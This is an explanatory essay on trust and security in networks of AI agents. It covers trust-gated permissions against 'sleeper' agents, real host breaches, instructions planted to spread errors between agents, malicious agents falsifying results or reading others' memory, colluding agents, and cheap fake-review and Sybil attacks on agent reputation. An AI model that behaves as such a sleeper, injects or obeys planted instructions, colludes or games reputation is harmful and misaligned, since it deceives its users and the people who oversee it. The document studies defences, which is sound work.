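A network that checks agents' work may still need to estimate how far to trust each agent, if only to decide what that agent may do next. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proposes recalculating each agent's permissions after every interaction and withdrawing them when trust falls. This is meant to stop "sleeper" agents, which behave well until they get access to something valuable.

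The system gives each agent five scores, for the reliability of its claims, its behaviour, how well it keeps to its role, its accountability to others and its compliance with the institution's rules. Each score comes from repeated checks and equals

a / (a + b),

where a measures recent successes and b recent failures. In the version that Nipu and colleagues simulated, a success adds 1 to a, a failure adds 3 to b, and old results gradually fade. Trust is therefore easier to lose than to gain. An agent that passes 90 per cent of its checks settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75. One that passes 30 per cent settles at about 0.13.

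The system then combines the five scores so that the lowest has the most influence. For example, two equally weighted scores of 0.8 and 0.2 would combine to about 0.22, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. Unreliable claims also reduce the other four scores. An agent keeps a permission only while its combined score, and any individual scores that the permission requires, stay above set thresholds. Nipu and colleagues prove that good behaviour can't make up for a collapse in reliability. With five equal weights, the combined score is never more than 1.31 times the lowest.

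A numerical simulation tested this on a single agent 400 times, without running a language model. After 80 steps, the agent began to fail 70 per cent of the checks on its claims, up from about 10 per cent, but remained as cooperative as before. The system withdrew the risky permission an average of 3.1 steps later, while a system that looked only at behaviour would never have withdrawn it.

That speed probably depends on a strict threshold. Under the published formula, three steps lower the reliability score only from 0.75 to about 0.7, so the combined score must have been just above the threshold of 0.55 before anything went wrong. An honest agent could therefore also lose its permission after a short run of bad luck. A lower threshold would spare more honest agents but let a sleeper keep its permission for longer.

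Nipu and colleagues also assume that every check gives useful information straight away. This is realistic for a coding agent whose programs have to pass tests, but not for a forecaster. By the time a forecast proves wrong, Agent 7 will have had the sales records for months.

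## Does removing the central host make a swarm safer?

Removing the central host does not necessarily make a swarm safer. Every proposal to remove it starts from the fact that a host is a single point of failure, and without one, agents may all fail at once less often. But individual agents may fail more often, and there may be nobody checking their work.

### One host against a hundred

Suppose a host serves 100 agents and has a 1 per cent chance each year of falling to an intruder, who then controls all 100. Compare this with 100 agents that each have a separate host, where every host has the same 1 per cent chance and the break-ins are independent. The expected number of agents lost is one a year in both cases, because 0.01 × 100 = 100 × 0.01. The risk of a disaster is very different:

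| | One shared host | 100 separate hosts | 100 hosts that share a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of agents lost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of losing at least one | 1% | 63% | 60% |
| Chance of losing all 100 | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 0.1% |

In the last column, each host still has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, but a tenth of that risk comes from a flaw in software that all of them run. This small shared risk makes the loss of all 100 agents a realistic possibility again.

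The retailer owns only one purchasing agent, and its chance of losing that agent is 1 per cent in each of the three cases. The difference between the cases matters to anyone who depends on the whole swarm, such as an insurer who could cope with losing one agent a year but not 100 on the same day.

In practice, the chance of being compromised would differ between large and small hosts. A large host can afford a security team, and most small owners can't. If each separate host had a 3 per cent chance of being compromised, the expected loss would triple. But an attacker has more reason to spend months on a host that guards 100 agents than on one that guards only one.

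The arithmetic also holds only if a compromised agent harms no others. If a job passes through k agents on separate hosts and any of them can ruin it, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. This is about 3 per cent for three agents and almost 10 per cent for ten, compared with 1 per cent under the shared host. Separate hosts therefore make a swarm safer when its agents can replace one another, but less safe when each agent depends on the one before it.

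### Three hosts that failed

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority. It used its keys to sign certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and Dutch government services, and software around the world accepted those certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs how the company lost control of its keys. An intruder got into its web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The certificate servers were in a highly secured room with no direct connection to the internet, but the intruder reached them through other machines on the company's network and eventually compromised all eight.

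DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the attack. But it had missed a certificate for Google's websites, which attackers used for weeks to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran. This may have exposed their email and passwords. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises DigiNotar, which later went bankrupt, for not telling its customers or the authorities immediately.

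Investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, because the intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which were stored on the breached servers. Nobody could rely on the genuine certificates either, so legitimate customers lost theirs.

The attack worked because a browser accepts a certificate for any website from any authority on its list. Adding authorities of this kind increases the risk. Suppose 100 agents all accept 100 identity hosts, each of which can vouch for anyone and has an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised. An intruder then has a 63 per cent chance of being able to impersonate someone to all 100 agents, compared with 1 per cent under a single host. Extra hosts help only if each can vouch for a limited set of names, or if several have to agree. The Agent Name Service will face this choice if its planned market of registration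 authorities develops. Its public log should at least let a company spot a registration of its domain that it never requested.

Smithery hosts MCP servers, the programs through which agents reach tools. In June 2025, it controlled more than 3,000 of them, and clients' requests often contained access keys for other services. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, discovered that anyone who submitted a server could read files on the machine that prepared the server for use. One file contained a credential with far more access than it needed, which let its holder run commands on any of the hosted servers. An intruder could have collected thousands of clients' keys to hundreds of services, or fed false instructions to the agents that used the servers.

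GitGuardian reported no evidence that anyone had done this. Smithery replaced the credential the day after it received the warning and finished the repair a day later. If 3,000 owners had been running the same faulty software themselves, each would have had to install the repair, and some probably never would have. Smithery could also have remained the host and limited the damage by using a separate credential for each server.

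Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in January 2026, held its agents' login tokens, their private messages and all the posts they read. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that a missing access rule let anyone read and change the entire database. The database contained tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which included keys to OpenAI accounts. An intruder could have posted as any agent, or rewritten existing posts to plant instructions for thousands of other agents to read, including agents that ran on secure machines. Moltbook closed the last gap just over three hours after Wiz first made contact.

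The database also showed that the 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook claimed more than 1.6 million agents by the time Fortune (2026) reported on the findings. It did not limit registrations and could not tell whether an agent or a person had written a post. It therefore had the weaknesses of a central host without the main benefit, control over false identities.

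Of these three failures, only DigiNotar's is known to have harmed anyone. The three cases show how far the damage from one host can spread, but not how often hosts fail. A break-in at a small server that serves one agent rarely makes the news, so a list of famous failures will always make large hosts look worse.

### Where an error starts

A swarm can also fail without a break-in, because agents read one another's output and may repeat a mistake. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false but plausible notice about a data source in one agent's instructions and counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. They used six common software frameworks for building teams of agents.

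In two of the frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, a hub agent directs the workers. The error reached every agent in both when it started at the hub, but only 9.7 per cent of agents in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI when it started at a worker. Teams without a hub did no better. In the two frameworks where all agents read one another's messages, the error spread to nearly every agent within three steps.

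Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a formula like those used for epidemics. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i has adopted the error. An agent that reads an affected agent's message catches the error with probability β, and an affected agent drops it again with probability δ. After one more round, agent i's probability is

(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ)],

where Π multiplies the terms for every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The first part covers agents that already had the error and kept it, and the second covers agents that have just caught it.

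For teams without a hub, the best-fitting values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. Suppose five such agents all read one another and one starts with the error. The probability that any given one of the others has adopted it is 37 per cent after one round, 73 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three. Each message is less likely to pass on the error than in a team with a hub, where β was 0.67, but there are many more messages. The very low δ means that agents hardly ever corrected the error on their own.

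Giving an agent the role of reviewer did not reliably stop the spread. In five of the six frameworks, including some with a reviewer, every agent ended up affected. The error also became harder to correct as more work relied on it. The team had produced one round of such work by the second step and almost four by the sixth.

These tests probably exaggerate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because Xie and colleagues put the error in the agents' instructions, which agents are built to follow. In a separate test, they sent false claims as ordinary messages. A plain claim usually failed to corrupt the final result. A claim that appeared to come from someone in authority succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time in five of the frameworks, but only 32 to 52 per cent of the time in CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both have a hub, yet the claim succeeded every time in LangGraph. Having a hub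 therefore matters less than how well the hub checks what it receives.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about hubs. The study tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures with equal computing budgets. The tasks included financial analysis, web research and programming. In "independent" teams, agents worked alone and their answers were simply joined together. In "decentralised" teams, agents debated with one another, and in "centralised" teams they worked under an orchestrator. "Hybrid" teams had an orchestrator and some direct contact between workers.

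| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Tasks solved | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Extra computation | – | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |

The amplification figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures created for the agents. They don't mean that decentralised teams gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as centralised ones; decentralised teams solved slightly more tasks. When Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification on its own did not significantly predict success.

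An orchestrator still caught mistakes. Agents sometimes left out a fact established in an earlier step. This happened in 24.1 per cent of cases with independent agents, 11.2 per cent with decentralised ones and 8.3 per cent with centralised ones. The orchestrator reduced these omissions by comparing the workers' results before combining them. Debate has a similar effect because agents can challenge one another, but independent agents have neither safeguard.

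Both findings can be true because they concern errors that start in different places. An orchestrator can stop a worker's mistake before it reaches the other workers, which also explains the low figures Xie and colleagues found for errors that start with a worker. But nothing checks the orchestrator, so its own mistakes reach every worker.

Take a team of one hub and four workers, and suppose that an error is equally likely to start with any of the five. With the LangGraph figures, the average share of agents affected is

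0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 9.7% ≈ 28%.

The CrewAI figures give about 33 per cent for a team with a hub. In a team without one, the share is close to 100 per cent wherever the error starts. A hub is therefore a good defence against accidents but a poor one against an attacker who can choose where to strike, because the attacker will choose the hub and reach every agent.

Neither study tested removing an identity host like SAGA's Provider or DigiNotar. Such a host holds keys but doesn't check anyone's work, while an orchestrator can check work without holding anyone else's keys. The failures of the three hosts support dividing up the keys. A swarm can do that and still keep a checker, with another to check its work, as the experiments suggest it should.

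For some jobs, a single agent may be better than a swarm. Kim and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier. Their most robust finding was that adding agents tended to make results worse when a single agent could already solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Today's models are stronger, so they almost certainly pass that mark on many more tasks. The type of task matters too. Teams under an orchestrator did 81 per cent better than a single agent at financial analysis, where several agents can work in parallel, but 50 per cent worse at planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last.

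### When a task passes from agent to agent

Agents with different owners may not accept one another as a hub. They can instead pass a task along a chain, with each agent doing the part it can and choosing which agent gets the rest. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou et al., 2026) tests what one malicious agent can do in such a chain. In its experiments, four agents worked on tasks that none could solve alone, because each had only some of the necessary facts. One of the four, chosen at random, was malicious.

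Without a malicious agent, a team built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 91 per cent of the tasks. When one agent in four was malicious, about 70 per cent of tasks passed through it, and all of those tasks failed if it gave the user a false answer. It could therefore ruin about 70 per cent of the tasks that the team would otherwise have solved. This is the same weakness of chains that the earlier arithmetic showed, since a typical task took three steps and each step was another chance to meet the bad agent.

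Subtler attacks succeeded less often. When the malicious agent falsified only an intermediate result, 46 per cent of the tasks that reached it failed. With a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, 86 per cent failed. A malicious agent could also make the team process 7.7 times the normal amount of text, or obtain up to 94 per cent of the relevant past tasks in another agent's memory. Those tasks might include the retailer's sales records.

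Laws and colleagues propose a signed record of the whole chain. The user signs the task, a deadline and a list of permitted agents. Each agent then signs its own message, which includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can later change, remove or reorder a step unnoticed. If something goes wrong, an auditor checks the signatures and asks a language model to read the record and identify the agent responsible. The auditor included the malicious agent among its suspects 98 per cent of the time, but for some attacks it could only narrow the suspects to two agents, the sender and receiver of a message.

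The 98 per cent result doesn't show how often the auditor would accuse an honest agent that had made a mistake, because Laws and colleagues told it to assume that an attack had taken place. They also assumed that malicious agents don't work together, but the person who owns 12 of the retailer's 20 agents could have them cover for one another.

The record also does not stop the culprit from working elsewhere. Smithery and Moltbook could each repair their systems for everyone within days or hours. Reid and colleagues point out that as agents move from one organisation into open environments, the organisation loses its hold over controls, which come to depend on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action. In an open network, the retailer can stop hiring the culprit and publish the evidence, but can't make other buyers read it.

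### What stays central without a host

The signed record needs a public directory that shows which key belongs to which agent. Anyone who could change that directory could make an honest agent look guilty. The record also needs an auditor both sides trust, though users with access to a language model can do the audit themselves.

Xie and colleagues propose a more centralised defence against spreading errors. A program intercepts every message between agents, splits it into separate claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It blocks any that contradict the record and can check uncertain ones against outside evidence. This kept the error out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs. But whoever controls the record decides what the agents can tell one another, even in a team with no hub.

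Some designs keep a central host to manage the work and decentralise only the records. *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes a system in which an orchestrator divides up a job, chooses an agent for each part, grades the results and sends poor work back. Smart contracts store the registry of agents, the history of tasks and each agent's reputation. In tests with malicious agents, the system contained 99.3 per cent of their bad output and completed 99.8 per cent of tasks.

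Those results depend on an honest orchestrator. If an intruder made the orchestrator give a friend's agent full marks, the blockchain would store those marks just as it stores fair ones, and that agent would get more work. Kumal and colleagues call their design a hybrid, and its records would help an outsider investigate the orchestrator later. But the design still has the single point of failure that they criticise in other systems.

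A registry with no orchestrator still depends on its contract's code. Byzantine agreement can't protect an ERC-8004 registry from a mistake in that code, because all the computers that keep the registry run the same code. If a flaw let a stranger take over any agent's identity, every honest computer would record the theft as valid. The flaw would be permanent unless somebody held a key that let them replace the code, and that person would in effect be a host.

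Ownership can be concentrated even when the registry is not. One way to measure this is the effective number of owners,

1 / (x₁² + x₂² + …),

where each x is one owner's share of the agents. With 20 equal owners, the answer is 20. In the retailer's case, one person owns 12 of the 20 agents and eight others own one each, so the effective number is 1 / (0.6² + 8 × 0.05²) ≈ 2.6. The retailer sees 20 names, but the market is about as concentrated as one with two or three equal owners. On Moltbook, a thief who took over one owner's account would have got 88 agents on average. ERC-8004 also counts identities and not the people behind them, so a large number of registered agents is no evidence that control is widely spread.

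Agents with no host, owner or contract in common may still use the same signature algorithm. Certificates, signed A2A cards, blockchain payments and the record that Laws and colleagues propose all depend on nobody being able to produce a valid signature without the private key. Anyone who found a practical way to forge signatures under a widely used algorithm could impersonate every agent that relied on it.

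A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the most widely used kinds today. Laws and colleagues tested their signed record with an elliptic-curve algorithm, Ed25519, so it is vulnerable too. In August 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published standards for signatures that should resist quantum computers, but they protect an agent only after its owner has replaced its keys.

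A host would make it easier to switch to those standards, because it could set a deadline and refuse any agent that had not changed its keys by then. In an open registry, each owner has to act separately, and an agent whose owner has lost interest would keep an identity that others might be able to forge. Some owners would also have good reason to delay, because if an agent's public key is its identifier, changing the key gives the agent a new identity with no reviews.

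## Can reputation survive when identities are free?

Good reviews give an owner a reason to keep the same key, but only if other owners can't get equally good reviews without earning them. Between 2002 and 2005, computer scientists worked out much of how free identities affect reputation. ERC-8004's public registries now show what happens among AI agents.

### Why a network can't count its owners

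*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines how a computer could tell whether two names on a network belong to two different parties. The computer can rely only on an authority it trusts, tests it runs itself, and the word of members it has already accepted. Even assuming that the network delivers every message and nobody can break the encryption, Douceur found that the tests and the word of other members were not enough without an authority.

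A test has to require something that one party couldn't do alone. Suppose the purchasing agent sends each of the 20 strangers a different puzzle at the same moment and gives them a minute to solve it. Each stranger must find a piece of text that, combined with a given random number, has a digital fingerprint ending in a long row of zeros. The only method is trial and error, and each extra zero doubles the work, but checking a solution takes a single step.

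The puzzle has to be easy enough that the honest owner with the least computing power can solve it within the minute. An owner with 12 times as much computing power can therefore solve 12 puzzles in that time and pass as 12 agents. Everyone must also take the test at the same time. If agents can join whenever they like, as on ERC-8004, even a machine that solves only one puzzle a minute can collect 1,440 identities a day.

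Vouching makes this worse. Suppose the network admits any newcomer that three members vouch for. An owner who passes the test three times can use those three identities to admit any number of others. Even an owner with only the smallest machine can gain many identities if the honest members test newcomers at different times. With 300 honest members, the owner can show a different name to each group of three and end up with 100 identities, each vouched for by three honest members.

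To prevent one party from posing as many, a network would need all parties to have nearly equal resources, would have to test everyone at once, and would have to require each identity to be vouched for by more members than there are dishonest ones. Douceur concluded that no large network could meet these conditions. They are even harder to meet with AI agents than with the computers of 2002, because an owner can now rent computing power by the minute.

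People can come closer to meeting them. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) mentions "pseudonym parties", where people prove in person that they are distinct. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two. This could limit the number of owners, but each owner could still run any number of agents.

An authority doesn't automatically solve the problem either. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that the authority must ensure each party gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur offered no method for doing so. SAGA's identity check has the same gap.

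The retailer may not need to count owners, though. If extra identities couldn't improve an agent's standing, it wouldn't matter how many there were.

### The copied graph

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric scoring rule has this property. A rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the agents are, so two agents who swapped places in the pattern would also swap scores.

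The proof works by copying. Suppose Agents 8 and 9 have each given Agent 7 a good rating, and nobody has rated Agents 8 or 9. Any useful rule would rank Agent 7 above Agent 9. Agent 9's owner now creates three new identities, 7′, 8′ and 9′, and has them repeat the same ratings:

```
  Original ratings            Copy made by Agent 9's owner

  8 ───> 7 <─── 9             8′ ───> 7′ <─── 9′
```

If every agent changed places with its copy, the diagram would show the same pattern. A symmetric rule must therefore give 7′ the same score as 7. Agent 9 ranked below Agent 7, but its owner now has an identity that ties with Agent 7. A buyer who picks at random among the top-rated agents would choose the fake half the time, or 99 per cent of the time if the owner made 99 copies.

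The same attack works on a graph of any size, because the attacker can copy the whole graph, including the best agent. It also works against any symmetric formula when identities and ratings are free. The theorem therefore covers a count of good reviews, a plain average over all reviewers, and EigenTrust when every agent gets the same trust in advance. The only exception is a formula that always ranks everyone equally, which doesn't help a buyer choose between agents.

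A person looking at the diagram might suspect that one half is fake, but could not tell which half from the ratings. If the retailer had hired Agent 8 before, it could tell, because following the ratings outwards from Agent 8 would lead it to Agent 7 and never to the copy.

### Protecting a score and protecting a rank

Rules that start from particular agents are asymmetric, and Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which such rules resist false identities. If a rule protects scores, an owner can't use extra identities to get a higher score than one agent would have had. If it also protects ranks, the owner can't use them to overtake any other agent. Protecting scores isn't enough to protect ranks, because an agent can rise in the ranking by lowering another agent's score.

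Maximum flow, the basis of Bazaar, protects scores but not ranks. Suppose the retailer trusts Agent 5 for $5 and Agent 6 for $4. Agent 5 trusts Agent 7 for $3, and Agent 6 trusts Agent 7 for $4:

| | Agent 5's score | Agent 7's score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow | 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Maximum flow after Agent 5 stops trusting Agent 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Strongest single path | 5 | 4 |
| Strongest single path after Agent 5 stops trusting Agent 7 | 5 | 4 |

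Under maximum flow, Agent 5 can't raise its own score, but it takes first place by withdrawing its support from Agent 7, which doesn't require a false identity.

The strongest-path rule prevents this. It scores an agent by its single strongest path from the buyer, and a path is only as strong as its weakest arrow. Any path that runs through Agent 5 is no stronger than Agent 5's own strongest path. An agent that ranks above Agent 5 must have a stronger path that avoids it, and Agent 5 can't weaken that path. The drawback is that ten independent recommendations count for no more than one.

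Protecting each score also doesn't limit the total an attacker can take. If Agent 12 has a maximum-flow score of $18 with the retailer, it can pass that trust to 1,000 new identities, and each will score $18 too. A buyer that treats the scores as separate spending limits could lose $18,000. AgentValve avoids this by reserving trust when an agent spends it, so the identities have to share the same $18.

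Later work shows that an asymmetric rule can resist false identities, but that asymmetry alone doesn't guarantee it. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the sybil-proofness of accounting mechanisms*, studied networks whose members do work for one another and use scores to decide whom to serve. They proved that under reasonable assumptions no scoring rule for such a network is fully proof against false identities, though maximum flow offers limited protection. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, went beyond Cheng and Friedman's results and proposed a minimal set of requirements for resisting the most profitable attacks.

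### What the ERC-8004 registries contain

ERC-8004 leaves the choice of scoring rule to buyers, though its designers warn against averaging everyone's reviews and expect other services to work out which reviewers deserve attention. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and review on three blockchains, from the launch on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on the other two a few days later, until 13 May:

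| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Share of agents owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviews with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |

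Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 agents, or 7 per cent, had a valid file that listed a service. The number of working agents is probably lower, because an owner can list a service that doesn't work. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of agents had no link to a registration file. Xiong and colleagues also found that fewer than 1 per cent of agents had an owner who had both filled in the file reasonably well and done anything with the registration after setting it up.

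Ownership on Ethereum and Base was very concentrated, and even more so at the start. In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, Liu (2026) found that the first 10,000 agents appeared within eight hours and belonged to 394 wallets. Ten of those wallets owned 51 per cent of the agents. Liu could retrieve and read registration files for only 72 of the 10,000 agents.

One owner can have many wallets, however, and one wallet can hold identities for many owners, so the figures can understate or overstate concentration. One platform's account on Base received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses, so a large holding may belong to a service that registers agents for its customers. Ownership looks much more equal on BNB Smart Chain, but more than half of the agents there have the same description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain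 reputation", so they may come from a single operator or platform even if each has its own wallet.

Zhang and colleagues report that blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October, over three times the May total for these three networks. The October figure doesn't show how many of those agents work.

The reviews are hard to interpret. Some reviewers score out of 5 and others out of 100, even under the same tag, and several hundred entries on Base record revenue in dollars, so a plain average is meaningless. An agent's scores on different networks are also almost unrelated. Among 159 agents with reviews on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05. It should have been much higher if both scores measured how good an agent was.

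There is also little evidence that the reviewers were customers. Xiong and colleagues found that only 6.2 per cent of reviewers on Base had ever paid anyone using the type of payment that x402 uses. Some of the others may have paid another way or tried a free service, but a buyer reading the registry can't tell which ones.

### A good score for three cents

An attacker can change an agent's score by paying only the network's fee for each review. The median fee was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base.

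Suppose an agent has n reviews with an average of m, and its owner wants an average of at least 90. The number of false reviews of 100 that this takes is

n × (90 − m) / (100 − 90), rounded up.

Agent 12's three real customers gave it an average score of 55. To pass 90, it needs more than 3 × 35 / 10 = 10.5 false reviews with a score of 100, so its owner's other agents supplied 11. On Base, those 11 reviews would cost about three cents. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each network could pass 90 with one extra review.

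This calculation assumes that every review is between 0 and 100. The contract doesn't enforce a range, so a single extreme review can move any average. The most-reviewed agent in the data had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9. One review of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting reviews to a fixed range and using the median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme reviews. This would stop the attack that uses a single extreme review, but the median is also a symmetric rule, so an attacker can still beat it by posting enough false reviews. Four false reviews of 100 would make Agent 12's scores 40, 55, 70, 100, 100, 100 and 100, with a median of 100. On Base, this attack would cost one cent.

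The sums at risk were also small. Among agents on Base that had received any identifiable payments, the typical agent had received 70 cents in total, and the average was $16.74. Those sums are still far more than the cost of a false review, but they are so small that the registries have not yet faced attackers with a lot to gain.

### Who paid the reviewers' first fees

A new blockchain address can't pay fees until somebody sends it some of the network's currency, so Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers who might be working together by tracing who had first funded each one, then who had first funded that funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same address, and combined groups across networks when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one.

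| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one flagged review | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no reviews once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain and Base, removing the flagged reviews would leave most rated agents with no reputation at all.

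Judging by their behaviour, the reviewers in some groups were almost certainly coordinated. One operator on Base funded 80 addresses that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the addresses then did nothing more. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews, about three quarters of the network's total, and most of their scores were 70.

But shared funding alone is weak evidence. Suppose the retailer and a hospital both buy their first coins from the same cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange may send the coins to both from one wallet, and the method would then treat them as partners. Even if each first moved the coins through a wallet of its own, the method would trace them back to the common source. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but they don't mention excluding exchanges' wallets. A platform that gives each new customer a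 little currency for fees would cause the same problem.

On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6 per cent of the reviews that came with proof of payment, the same share as among reviews with no evidence. If the flags mostly caught fake customers, the share should have been lower among reviews with proof of payment. Most of the payments were real, but nearly all went into an escrow account that many agents share, so they can't be used to tell which agent did the work. Either the owners of false identities were also paying their own agents or the flags caught many ordinary customers, and there isn't enough data to tell which.

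Coordinated reviewers may also not be trying to deceive anyone. For example, a monitoring service could use 20 addresses to report whether agents are online. Among agents with both flagged and other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the typical agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, which fits deliberate inflation, but lowered it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base.

The method can miss real rings too. The operator of the 80 addresses on Base paid them through a smart contract, which the main count excludes as a funder. Xiong and colleagues found that group only by tracing the contract's payments back to the person behind them. An attacker who knows the method could also evade it by funding each address from a different source.

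The percentages are therefore best read as the share of reviewers with a common source of funds, not the share who are frauds. Even if every flagged reviewer were innocent, the scores would still be unreliable, because almost no review comes with evidence of a purchase and anyone can change a score for a few cents.

### Trust borrowed from an easier job

Honest records can also mislead buyers. When separate scores for each kind of work rest on too little evidence, one remedy is to borrow evidence from related work, assuming that an agent that cleans data well probably forecasts well too.

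Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, a paper from June, examined what this borrowing gains and what it risks. They estimate agent i's ability at skill k as

Σⱼ wₖⱼnᵢⱼoᵢⱼ / Σⱼ wₖⱼnᵢⱼ,

where Σⱼ adds up over all skills j. Here nᵢⱼ is the number of jobs of kind j that the agent has done, and oᵢⱼ is its average result, from 0 to 1. The weight wₖⱼ is 1 for skill k itself, β for related skills and 0 for the rest. They set β to 0.1 in their main tests, so ten related jobs count as much as one direct job.

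Suppose Agent 7 has made 20 forecasts with an average result of 0.8 and done 20 data-cleaning jobs with an average of 0.9. Its estimate for forecasting is

(20 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.9) / (20 + 0.1 × 20) ≈ 0.81.

Agent 9 has never made a forecast but has cleaned one dataset perfectly. Its estimate is

(0.1 × 1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1) = 1.

Agent 9 gets the job. The weight β = 0.1 was supposed to make the borrowed evidence count for less, but it cancels out because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A smaller β wouldn't help unless it were zero. Limiting how many easy jobs count wouldn't help either, since one is enough. Even a perfect identity check wouldn't stop Agent 9, because it hasn't lied or used a false identity.

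Xia and Wang tested the attack on published results for 14 agents from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks in simulated apps and a program checks the outcome. The agents combined several ways of organising the work with four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. All four models are now far behind the best, but the cancellation follows from algebra, so it would affect agents built on any model.

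They added an attacker with a perfect record in a note-taking app and no record on phone tasks. Among the honest agents, ability at the two was closely related, with a correlation of 0.86, so using an agent's record in one to judge it on the other looked reasonable. They measured the harm as "regret", the gap in true ability between the best available agent and the one chosen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Regret on the phone tasks rose from 0 without the attacker to 0.94 with it, because every phone task went to the attacker, which couldn't do any of them.

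Only one of the four defences tested prevented this. It lets an agent borrow evidence for a skill only after the agent has done at least one job that uses that skill, and it brought regret back to 0. Estimating the weights from the data failed because note-taking and phone skills were in fact related. Capping the borrowing also failed. A detector flagged the attacker every time, but this made no difference unless somebody acted on the warning.

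An attacker can get past the working defence by attempting one phone task and failing. The failure counts against it, so it needs many more easy successes to compensate. In the AppWorld test, the attacker needed 64 easy successes. In the forecasting example, Agent 9 would need 43 perfect data-cleaning jobs to overtake Agent 7 after one failed forecast. If the forecast takes six months to fail, Agent 9 could collect customers in the meantime.

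Xia and Wang didn't test a common statistical remedy, which is to start every agent with a few imaginary average results. Suppose each agent starts with two imaginary forecasts that scored 0.5. Agent 7's estimate falls slightly, to 0.78. Agent 9's falls from 1 to

(2 × 0.5 + 0.1) / (2 + 0.1) ≈ 0.52,

and it would need 27 perfect data-cleaning jobs to overtake Agent 7. This doesn't stop the attack either, but it raises the price without a fixed rule about who may borrow.

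The gain from skill scores may not be worth much risk. The best single AppWorld agent completed 48.8 per cent of tasks, and choosing the best agent for each app would have raised this to 54.2 per cent. Some of that difference may be luck, since Xia and Wang picked each app's winner from the same results they used to measure the gain. The gain also required no borrowing, because each agent had done about 24 tasks per app. In Xia and Wang's simulations, borrowing helped most when agents differed a lot and had done only one job per skill, cutting regret from 0.176 to 0.107. But a buyer in those conditions also has the least direct evidence to protect it from an agent like Agent 9.

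### Giving up the free score

In theory, a reputation score can't resist false identities if it costs nothing to earn, is the same for every buyer and treats all agents alike. The ERC-8004 data show how cheaply false identities could defeat such a score in practice. Scores can offer more limited resistance if designers make influence expensive or let buyers start from agents they already trust.

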